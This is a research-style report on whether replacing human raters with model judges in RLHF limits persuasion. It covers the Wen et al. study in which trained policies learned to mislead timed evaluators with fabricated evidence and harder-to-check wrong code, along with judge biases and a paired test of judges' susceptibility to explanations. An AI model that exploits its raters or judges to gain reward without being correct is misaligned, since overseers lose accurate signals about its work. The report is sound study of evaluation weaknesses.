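# Replacing human raters with model judges to limit persuasion in feedback training

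## Why replace human raters with a model judge

Developers of chat assistants first train a language model to predict text, then use ratings of its answers to adjust its behavior. The later stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A known weakness is that raters have limited time and cannot check everything, so they may give a high score to a fluent, confident answer that is wrong, and training then produces more answers like it. One proposed remedy is to replace the human raters with a second language model, called a model judge.

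### How feedback training works

The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, and human raters score each answer or pick the better of two. Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people can read, so developers usually collect some thousands of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a rater would give. Over many rounds, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This procedure does not distinguish answers that scored well because they were right from answers that scored well because they looked right.

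A model judge replaces the human rater in this loop. Its verdicts, called AI feedback, serve either as labels for training a reward model or directly as the policy's reward.

Human raters make mistakes, and they can also be persuaded. We can write a rating as *r* = *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the real quality of the answer, *b* is the shift caused by accompanying text that adds no quality, and *e* is random error. A rater's persuadability is the size of *b*. Random error, which comes from haste or a misread line, raises scores as often as it lowers them, and averaging over *n* independent raters divides its variance by *n*. Averaging doesn't reduce *b*, because the same confident paragraph pushes most raters in the same direction.

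Reinforcement learning widens the difference between random and systematic rater error. It optimises average reward, so random error merely slows learning, whereas a consistent bonus for confident prose teaches the policy to write that way. Two raters who are equally accurate on today's answers can therefore produce very different policies if one errs at random and the other errs in favour of confident prose. Measuring persuadability requires holding the answer fixed and varying the text around it.

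### Influence activity

Economists have a theory of this problem in firms. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) started from two facts: changing jobs is costly, and contracts do not compensate workers for every later decision that affects them. Employees will therefore spend working time trying to sway managers who have discretion over such decisions, which Milgrom called influence activity. He concluded that a well-designed organization limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter greatly to employees and little to the firm.

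He and John Roberts set out the argument more fully in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), drawing on a joint 1988 paper. Candidates for promotion neglect their current work to polish their credentials. Managers withhold or distort what they report, which leads the firm to make bad decisions. The firm's defences against this behaviour also do harm. For instance, when the firm restricts communication, it loses information it could have used.

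The economists Milgrom and Roberts explain why a supervisor with discretion cannot credibly promise to ignore all attempts at influence. A firm may announce that it will promote the most productive worker, so that everyone works hard. But once the work is done, the firm does better by promoting whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Employees foresee this and work on their qualifications. The supervisor also depends on employees for information, often on the people the decision affects. Milgrom and Roberts therefore hold that influence costs persist even under an honest and intelligent supervisor.

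Feedback training has much the same structure. Raters have discretion, since no rule fixes the right score for an open-ended answer in advance. They also depend on the model they are evaluating for information, because its answer and explanation are often all they have. And a trainer who tells raters to disregard persuasive wording faces a version of the supervisor's difficulty. A conscientious rater will still read the explanation because it may help them find an error, even though it may also mislead them.

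The analogy breaks down over the employee's state of mind. An employee has a private stake and a picture of the boss, and plans accordingly, but a policy can become more persuasive without intending to persuade or representing the rater at all. Its answers vary, those that happen to contain a neat quotation or a well-ordered argument score a little higher, and the algorithm makes them more frequent. Selection replaces the calculation in the economic model, so evidence that a model has no wish to mislead anyone would not show that its training is free of influence activity. Influence also takes an employee hours of work, which sets a natural limit, while a policy can add a paragraph with almost no effort. The trainer does have one advantage over the employer, because employees can anticipate a weakness that the boss has never shown, whereas a policy responds only to scores it has received.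 A rater's blind spot therefore has no effect on training if no answer ever falls in it.

The theory gives little support for replacing the supervisor while leaving the discretion in place. The remedies in Milgrom and Roberts are to change the stakes (with pay and promotion rules that leave employees nearly indifferent to the decision), reduce contact between decision makers and the people affected, or change the boundaries of the firm. None of them is to appoint a cleverer supervisor, and the theory suggests that influence activity would continue in some form adapted to the new evaluator, which this report calls relocation. However, a model judge may have less discretion than a person, since its operator can fix its instructions, freeze its parameters and decide exactly which parts of an answer it receives.

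### Evidence from timed evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment most often cited as evidence that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes how they trained two small models of that period, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reading comprehension and a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size on programming. They chose tasks with known right answers so that they could compare human approval with correctness.

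The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

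Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge the outputs of each policy before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task. For reading, they used 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. These evaluators saw the passage, the question, the two options and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide. For programming, they used ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the policy they were judging, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. They stated how confident they were that the output was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

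| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

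Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely moved. The false-positive rate here is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, computed only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only one wrong option per question, so the policy recommended the same wrong option both times and only its argument changed. The rise in that task's false-positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore close to a direct measurement of persuadability. The programming figure is a less direct measure, because two wrong programs can differ in how wrong they are.

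Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task under both conditions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's output (558 seconds against 540). The result also did not come from a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, in the order of the table.

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' written reasons to work out how training had changed the policies' output. Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments for wrong answers were also often inconsistent, and one switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. Wrong programs written after training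 had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests, and the programs passed the three to five simple tests they wrote. In one case, a wrong program from the trained policy passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

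### Whose judgments the training reward encoded

The experiment did not use the timed evaluators' verdicts in training, so the policy did not learn to fool them from their own feedback. In the task-specific reading setting, the reward model was trained on verdicts from an earlier debate experiment, whose judges had no time limit and assessed answers accompanied by arguments written by people or by GPT-4. In the general setting, it was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. The programming reward used no human ratings. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly write a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and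 better than true correctness did (0.49).

The persuasive habits carried over to people whose opinions had played no part in forming them, which suggests that the policy had picked up something that readers in general respond to. But the study does not show what happens when a policy trains on verdicts from the same hurried raters who later evaluate it. The programming setting is the most relevant to anyone considering a model judge, because an automatic evaluator set the reward there, without human raters, and people still accepted more wrong programs.

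In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report rewarding correctness instead. The reading policy earned reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming policy only for passing every test. On a random 160 of the 250 questions, correctness went up, the false-positive rate rose far less than under the imperfect rewards, and human approval rose slightly or even fell. So reinforcement learning does not produce misleading answers by itself; the incentive has to come from a gap between the reward and the truth. The results also show that approval is a poor measure of correctness. The reading policy became more accurate, but its reward did not depend on its explanations, which stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

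### A challenge to the reading result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reading setup had made honesty almost impossible. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but never the passage, so it could assess only whether an argument was plausible, not whether the answer was right. The policy received the passage cut to a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged the cut text insufficient to settle the question in 86 to 88% of cases. In their re-run of the original setup, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

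They then fixed the general-reward setting by giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance for two options. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the full passage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the misleading behaviour may have depended on the older model or on whether it wrote its answer before its reasons.

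Wen's team replied to the critics that flawed supervision was part of the design, since real raters cannot check long articles either. That is a fair description of many raters, but a weaker defence of the claim to have studied a standard training pipeline, because developers would normally let the policy read the text it answers questions about. Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their checks on programming were only exploratory, but showed that the policy's input cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

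Despite the dispute, the finding still holds that timed evaluators accepted the same wrong option more often when it came with a better argument. How often ordinary feedback training produces such arguments is much less certain than the 2024 figures suggest, and it probably depends on whether the reward is based on enough information to recognise a correct answer.

### How well models persuade people

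Experiments outside training also bear on this weakness in raters. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz of ten two-option questions. A partner tried to persuade the quiz taker over live chat to choose a particular answer. The partner was either another participant, who was paid for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and did not know which kind of partner they had. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

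Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer paid humans argued for 59.9% of the time. When arguing for the right answer, Claude succeeded in 88.6% of cases and the humans in 85.1%. When arguing for the wrong one, Claude succeeded in 45.7% of cases and the humans in 35.4%. Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer unaided, so the share Claude actually misled is lower than 45.7%, but this does not affect the ten-point gap between Claude and the humans. Claude's advantage faded over repeated interactions, and its size depended on the model. The researchers analyzed the chats and suggest that Claude was more persuasive because its messages expressed greater conviction.

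The wider literature up to that time shows no such consistent lead. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including an earlier version of the Claude quiz. The average difference between models and human persuaders was two hundredths of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.02), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied a great deal between studies. The model, format (a single message or a conversation) and subject together explained most of the variation, though seven studies are few for such an analysis. The search ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average mixes several generations of models and includes no recent ones.

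In feedback training, a policy competes for the rater's approval only with other versions of its own answer, so whether it can out-persuade a human matters less than it might seem. If people are about as open to a model's arguments as to a person's, training already has plenty to exploit. The models in these studies were also told to persuade and had no practice on their audience, whereas a policy in feedback training is not told to persuade but gets a very large number of scored attempts.

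### What the remedy assumes

The argument for a model judge needs three things to be true, and evidence for one of them does little to establish the others.

Replacing human raters with a model judge can limit persuasion only if the human raters are persuadable. The reading results and the quiz both support this for people in a hurry. They don't show how much an expert with plenty of time would be persuaded, but a developer who could afford such experts for every rating would have less need for a model judge.

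Model judges must also be harder to persuade than the people they replace. The best reason to expect this is that a model judge can process a full 5,000-token passage for every verdict, while nobody can carefully read that much text, about 3,700 words, in three minutes. That advantage disappears if the operator leaves the passage out, as the reward models in the 2024 experiment show. Even with the passage, a judge may give more weight to a confident tone than to the evidence. Language models learn from human writing, and often from human ratings, so they may have picked up some of the tastes that make people easy to persuade. Finding out whether this is true of a given judge requires a comparison on the same answers, with and without the persuasive text.

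Finally, training must not produce answers that persuade the model judge in new ways. Good results on a fixed set of texts cannot show this, because reinforcement learning produces answers unlike those in the set and reinforces the ones that score well. The programming experiment gives some reason for doubt. Its evaluator was a mechanical rule that flattery and confident prose could not sway, but training against it still produced wrong programs that passed the easy tests and whose errors people found harder to spot.

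## Choosing what the model judge does in training

A model judge has discretion, unlike the unit tests that set the reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which applied a fixed rule. How much discretion it has depends on the job its operator gives it. It can label pairs of answers for training a reward model, score every answer during training to set the reward directly, or check answers against a reference or a list of criteria. The choice also determines which parts of the policy's output the judge reads, and therefore which text could persuade it.

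### Labelling pairs for a reward model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The judge receives instructions, a prompt and two answers, and may write out some reasoning first. The operator then reads off the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2", which gives a label such as 0.6 to 0.4. The order of the answers affects the verdict, so the researchers ran every pair both ways and averaged the results. When they swapped the two answers, the smallest judge they tried still favoured the same position in 56% of pairs, and the largest in 18%.

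The judge has wide discretion because it is told to do little more than pick the better answer. It reads both answers whole, including any argument or assurance in them. But these answers usually come from the policy before reinforcement learning. During training, a reward model scores the policy's answers, and it has learned the judge's preferences only from the early ones. If the policy later develops a new way of sounding convincing, the judge never reads it, even if it would have marked it down. The researchers call such a reward model "stale". Retraining it on recent answers helps, but takes time.

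Comparing two answers, instead of scoring each one alone, cancels any persuasive shift they share. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the standard model of a comparison, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the answers' rewards. If we write each *r* as quality plus persuasive shift plus error, as before, the subtraction removes a shift *b* that both answers share. The reward model therefore learns nothing about confidence from two equally confident answers. When only one of them is confident, all of *b* stays in the difference and affects the label, and the reward model learns it as quality.

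### Using the judge's score as the reward

The operator can also drop the reward model and use the judge's scores directly as the reward. In the version that Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, *s* = Σ *i* · P(*i*), and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With a small judge in both cases, human evaluators preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, against 68% for the policy trained through a reward model. The researchers suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoids losing information in training a reward model, which can also become outdated.

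The judge now reads everything the policy writes during training. It can give low scores to new tricks that an outdated reward model would have missed, but the policy can also learn to exploit the judge's own weaknesses instead of a reward model's approximation of them. The judge has the most discretion in this setup, because the instructions define only the ends of the scale, with 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. It also scores each answer alone, so a bias that would affect two answers equally no longer cancels out as it would in a comparison.

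Some methods train on a model's evaluations without using ground-truth labels or a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach and builds on a 2024 method in which a frozen copy of the policy graded the policy's answers.

### Checking against a reference or criteria

Giving the judge a reference answer should leave it the least discretion. The judge only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches, and the operator can show it the final answer without the policy's explanation. This works only for questions with known answers, and it assumes that the judge follows the reference.

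Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested that assumption on thirteen judges. They took questions from four datasets, replaced the right reference with a wrong one, and wrote candidate answers that matched either the original or the replacement. A judge following instructions should accept any answer that matches the reference it is given. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. Across judges, most errors were rejections of answers that matched the replacement.

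The judges' own knowledge seems to explain this. The drop almost vanished when the replacement agreed with the answer the judge would have given, and it was smaller for facts that change quickly. Stronger instructions cut GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2. The paper concludes that the weakness persists in strong models, but in its results GPT-5 dropped by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. References are usually right, so the problem matters most when the reference is newer than the judge's training data or corrects a common mistake.

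A written criterion limits the judge's discretion only to the extent that someone could check whether a response meets it. "Does the summary state the author's age correctly?" leaves little discretion, but one criterion in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A judge applying that standard has about as much discretion as one asked which answer is better.

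An operator can also let the judge run tools to inspect the result of the policy's work, so that it depends less on the policy's account. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case where two judges still disagreed after examining the same database migration and confirming that all 200 rows had moved. The judge that had also received a false note from an "expert" pre-screening failed the run and scored it 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99.

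### The early comparisons with human feedback

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, was an early large-scale use of AI feedback. Its aims, which did not include resistance to persuasion, were to reduce the need for human labels, make the training criteria explicit and stop assistants from dodging difficult questions.

In the method's first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles, and Bai and colleagues trained a model on the rewrites. In the second, a judge compared pairs of answers, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each comparison. This produced 182,831 labels on harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human labels on helpfulness to train one reward model. In most runs the judge was a model with no feedback training. In a variant where the judge reasoned before its verdict, they used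 a model already trained on human ratings of helpfulness. This judge's verdicts were so confident that the policy learned to give more extreme answers, so they had to keep its probabilities between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers who compared the resulting models in conversation found the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained entirely on human feedback. Part of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. The workers in these tests were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question, whereas the earlier workers, whose labels trained the human-feedback models, picked the less harmful answer and so probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the constitutional models also began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

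A study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023, isolated the effect of the label source, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained small PaLM 2 models on three tasks, changing only whether people or a large PaLM 2 judge provided the labels for the reward model. Three human evaluators then ranked the outputs for each item. Because both kinds of training lengthened the summaries, from an average of 132 characters to just over 160, the researchers also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

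| Human evaluators' verdicts | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to starting model | 64% | 61% |
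| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: AI-feedback answers rated harmless | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless dialogue: human-feedback answers rated harmless | 76% | 78% |

AI and human feedback were statistically indistinguishable on summaries and helpful dialogue, and AI feedback did better on harmlessness. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

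### What parity leaves out

These results measure human approval, which can rise without correctness, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Two policies with equal approval may therefore be equally good and equally persuasive, or one may be better and the other more persuasive. Lee, Phatale and colleagues were not studying persuadability and did not measure it for either kind of rater.

When reading the summaries, the researchers noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age that the post never gave, where the AI-feedback policy did not. This suggests a possible benefit of AI feedback, but a blind comparison of 70 summaries on accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, so the benefit is unconfirmed. Both policies often added stray full stops or spaces to the ends of their summaries, possibly because their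 reward models scored such summaries higher. The researchers removed these extra characters before human evaluation.

The researchers chose the judge's prompt for each task by how often its verdicts agreed with human labels, which makes it even harder to take parity as evidence that the judge resists persuasion. The best prompt for summaries agreed with human labels 78% of the time, while human annotators agree with one another 73 to 77% of the time on that task. The best prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed about 69% and 72% of the time. If people rate confident answers too highly, a judge that shares their error scores better on this measure than one that does not. An operator who picks a judge for its agreement with human raters therefore also favors, to some extent, judges that share the raters' weaknesses.

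Later work gives reasons not to treat AI labels as equivalent to human ones. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model trained only on AI feedback became progressively less helpful, while one that kept the human helpfulness data did not. Crowdworkers again judged the models. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) assumes that AI labels are biased and combines a large number of them with a small set of high-quality human labels. However, it simulates bias by flipping 40% of labels at random, so its success in that test is weak evidence that the method would work with a judge that consistently favours confident prose.

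### What a judge brings from its own training

A judge's own training partly determines how far it shares the tastes of human raters. The PaLM 2 judges in the 2024 comparison were trained to follow instructions but had no reinforcement learning. The finished chat assistants now used as judges have usually had a good deal of feedback training, so the early parity results may understate how much today's judges share the tastes of the raters they replace.

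A model judge also has prior beliefs, in the limited sense that it tends to give certain answers whatever text it is rating. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these beliefs affect ratings of argument quality. It introduces ConvinceQA, a set of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, of which 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful. Fifteen models rated the persuasiveness of the arguments from 1 to 7. A second dataset, RevealQA, has 2,947 sentence pairs that differ only in the social group they name, and the models' ratings changed with the group.

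In the simplest test, models scored bare assertions with no supporting argument. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, while human raters gave both a 1. On harmful claims, the average gap between the two versions ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with DeepSeek v3.2 at 2.51. The largest gap in the study was 3.4. A one-sentence assertion that matched the judge's beliefs could score 6 or 7 while a well-made argument for the other side scored 1 or 2. The effect persisted under all four prompt wordings tested, including one that told the judge to ignore whether it agreed.

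Zahraei and colleagues also read the judge's reasoning for bare assertions that scored 5 or more. In 88% of these failures, the judge noted the lack of evidence but still gave a high score, typically because the claim was generally accepted. In another 11% it appealed to an unnamed scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited specific studies that the assertion never mentioned. So a judge's score may not reflect a weakness that its own reasoning identifies.

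To see where the effect comes from, the researchers followed one model, Tulu 3, through its training. On misinformation claims, the gap was 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. It rose to 3.29 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and was 3.14 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Human tastes usually enter a model during preference training, so making a model a more agreeable assistant may also make it a less neutral judge. The researchers attribute the effect to the training data and not to the DPO method, but the stages differed in both data and method, and results from one model family cannot separate the two.

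In ordinary feedback training, a judge ought to prefer true claims, so some of the gap on the bleach example would be legitimate. To rule out this explanation, Zahraei and colleagues used a fictional person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there is nothing true to know. After they trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 invented documents praising him, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6 and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. These are the most striking cases, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. Most of the models in the study were small, so the size of the effect in the strongest current judges is unknown.

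### Stubbornness can look like resistance

A judge with strong prior beliefs may score very well on a test of persuadability, because persuasive text will not change its verdict on an answer it already rates as wrong. Suppose a judge relies only on its prior beliefs, which are right on 80% of questions. Its persuadability is zero, but if it sets the reward, the policy loses reward for right answers on the other 20%, whatever evidence the policy offers. The policy also gains by agreeing with the judge, which is even easier than writing a persuasive paragraph.

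One of the follow-up tests by Zahraei and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell a judge that follows evidence from one that is easily fooled. They gave models an authoritative document supporting a false claim and counted how often the models rejected the claim anyway. Gemma-2-9B did so 90% of the time and GPT-4o mini 39%. Gemma did badly if the test measures whether a judge follows the evidence supplied, but well if it measures whether a judge can resist a forged document.

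A model's stubbornness is also not fixed. GPT-4o overrode many of the references in the swapped-reference study, but its accuracy on a hard multiple-choice exam fell to 27% under sustained misleading arguments in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025). *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* tested models as conversation partners, not as judges. The swapped-reference results suggest a partial explanation, since judges gave way more easily where their knowledge was weak. A judge may hold firm on familiar facts and yield on difficult questions, where a policy has the most to gain from persuasion.

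*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* therefore measures resistance to misleading arguments separately from acceptance of valid corrections, and its proposed training method uses examples of both. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), on models as aids to legal decisions, similarly holds that a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being impressionable. It also notes that hard legal questions have no agreed right answer to test against. On those questions, an operator cannot tell from a low persuadability score whether a judge is discerning or stubborn.

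## Testing whether a persuasive explanation changes the judge's verdict

Evaluators can tell a discerning judge from a stubborn one by using questions with known answers, asking for a verdict on the same answer with and without an explanation, and tallying the verdicts on right and wrong answers separately. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on fourteen judges that read images as well as text. Their benchmark, JUPE, also shows how to build one.

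### The paired test

The test starts with questions that have known answers, each paired with one fixed candidate answer. JUPE's questions are about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. The researchers removed every question that GPT-5.4 failed or flagged as ambiguous or mislabelled. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini then answered 180 of the rest, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Because a model rarely makes natural mistakes on easy questions, the researchers added 70 easy ones for which GPT-5.4 mini wrote a wrong answer on purpose, bringing the total to 250.

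Next, the judge rates the answer alone. In JUPE, it receives the image, the question and the answer, but no reference, and chooses one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The options appear in random order so that a preference for one letter doesn't consistently favor one verdict. The two "incorrect" verdicts count as rejections.

The tester then attaches an explanation, changes nothing else, and asks the judge again. JUPE uses three kinds of explanation, each 80 to 100 words long. A plain explanation is a justification the model writes for an answer it was given. A chain-of-thought explanation is the step-by-step reasoning the model wrote while reaching the answer. A persuasive explanation is that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 techniques, which include logical appeals, storytelling and threats. Each technique has two versions, one by a writer that could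 see the image and one by a writer that could not, which gives 82 persuasive texts per question.

The test also includes two controls. The empty explanation is generic text that refers to careful examination and key visual elements but includes nothing specific to the question. It shows how much verdicts change just because the prompt is longer or the judge has been asked again. The mismatched explanation is the reasoning for a different question in the same subject area, and it shows whether the judge attends to an explanation's content.

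### Why accuracy hides the damage

If half the answers in a test are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing, but catches no errors. Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones therefore need separate rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and should be high. The incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects, and should be low.

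In JUPE, when explanations were added, average accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, while the CRR fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Accuracy changed little because the judges also rejected fewer right answers, which nearly offset the drop in CRR. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, caught fewer errors even though its accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points.

Another measure is the share of a judge's correct rejections that an explanation overturns. Cai and colleagues point out that this share does not reflect how many correct rejections the judge made. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them after reading the explanations gets the same score as one that rejects four and then accepts two.

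### Separating skill from leniency

The two rejection rates still mix a judge's skill with its readiness to accept. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates them. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of support, which varies along a normal curve and is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. The judge accepts an answer when its support exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then CRR = Φ(*c* + *d′*/2) and IRR = Φ(*c* − *d′*/2). Solving for the two unknowns gives

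*d′* = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

*c* = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

where z, the inverse of Φ, turns a proportion into a normal score: z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge that cannot tell right from wrong has equal rejection rates and a *d′* of zero. A negative *c* means that the judge leans towards accepting.

For example, JUPE's average CRR without explanations was 42.4% and its average IRR was 23.3%, with normal scores of −0.192 and −0.729. So *d′* is −0.192 + 0.729 = 0.54, and *c* is half of −0.921, or −0.46. With plain explanations, the rates were 29.7% and 12.6%, with scores of −0.533 and −1.146, which gives a *d′* of 0.61 and a *c* of −0.84. With explanations, the judges were more willing to accept and no worse at telling right from wrong.

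The judges were not good at telling right answers from wrong ones to begin with. A judge with a *d′* of 0.54 would give the correct verdict only about 61% of the time, even with the best threshold. The method also assumes that support varies equally for right and wrong answers, and two rejection rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

Even though explanations leave the judge's discriminability unchanged, they can still distort training if the judge's acceptance is the reward. On these averages, the judge accepts a wrong answer without an explanation 57.6% of the time and a right one 76.7% of the time, so correcting a mistake raises the acceptance rate by 19 points. Adding a plain explanation to the wrong answer without correcting it raises the rate by nearly 13 points.

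### What the explanations did

This table gives averages over all fourteen judges on the 180 main questions. The last two columns are the average changes in criterion and discriminability. They differ slightly from the changes in the worked example because they are calculated from each judge's own rates.

| Text attached to the answer | CRR | IRR | Change in *c* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
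| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The criterion clearly shifted for all three real explanations. The changes in *d′* are within the margin of error, which for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so skill may still have risen or fallen modestly.

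Text with no real content made the judges slightly stricter, so length and a tone of careful reasoning do not explain the effect. Explanations written for other questions made all fourteen judges much stricter, and they rejected over half of the right answers. The instructions asked only whether the answer was correct, and reasoning about a different question has no bearing on that. The judges evidently treated a good explanation as evidence for the answer and a bad one as evidence against it.

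When wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" came with a real explanation, the judge accepted 36 to 39% of them and called 23% "definitely correct". With empty text instead, it accepted 10%, which is a fair estimate of how often these verdicts change regardless of the explanation.

Deliberate persuasion swayed judges no more than an ordinary justification did. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with the fall in CRR. Among the techniques whose writer could see the image, the average fall ranged from 9.1 points for positive emotional appeals to 15.2 for threats, with flattery and expert endorsement in between. Judges also disagreed about which techniques worked best. Screening answers for manipulative language would therefore miss much of the problem, since a sincere but mistaken explanation does as much damage.

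### Differences between judges

| Judge | CRR, none → plain | IRR, none → plain | Change in *c* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 → 33.0 | 6.1 → 7.1 | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1 → 35.4 | 13.3 → 9.6 | −0.17 | +0.04 |
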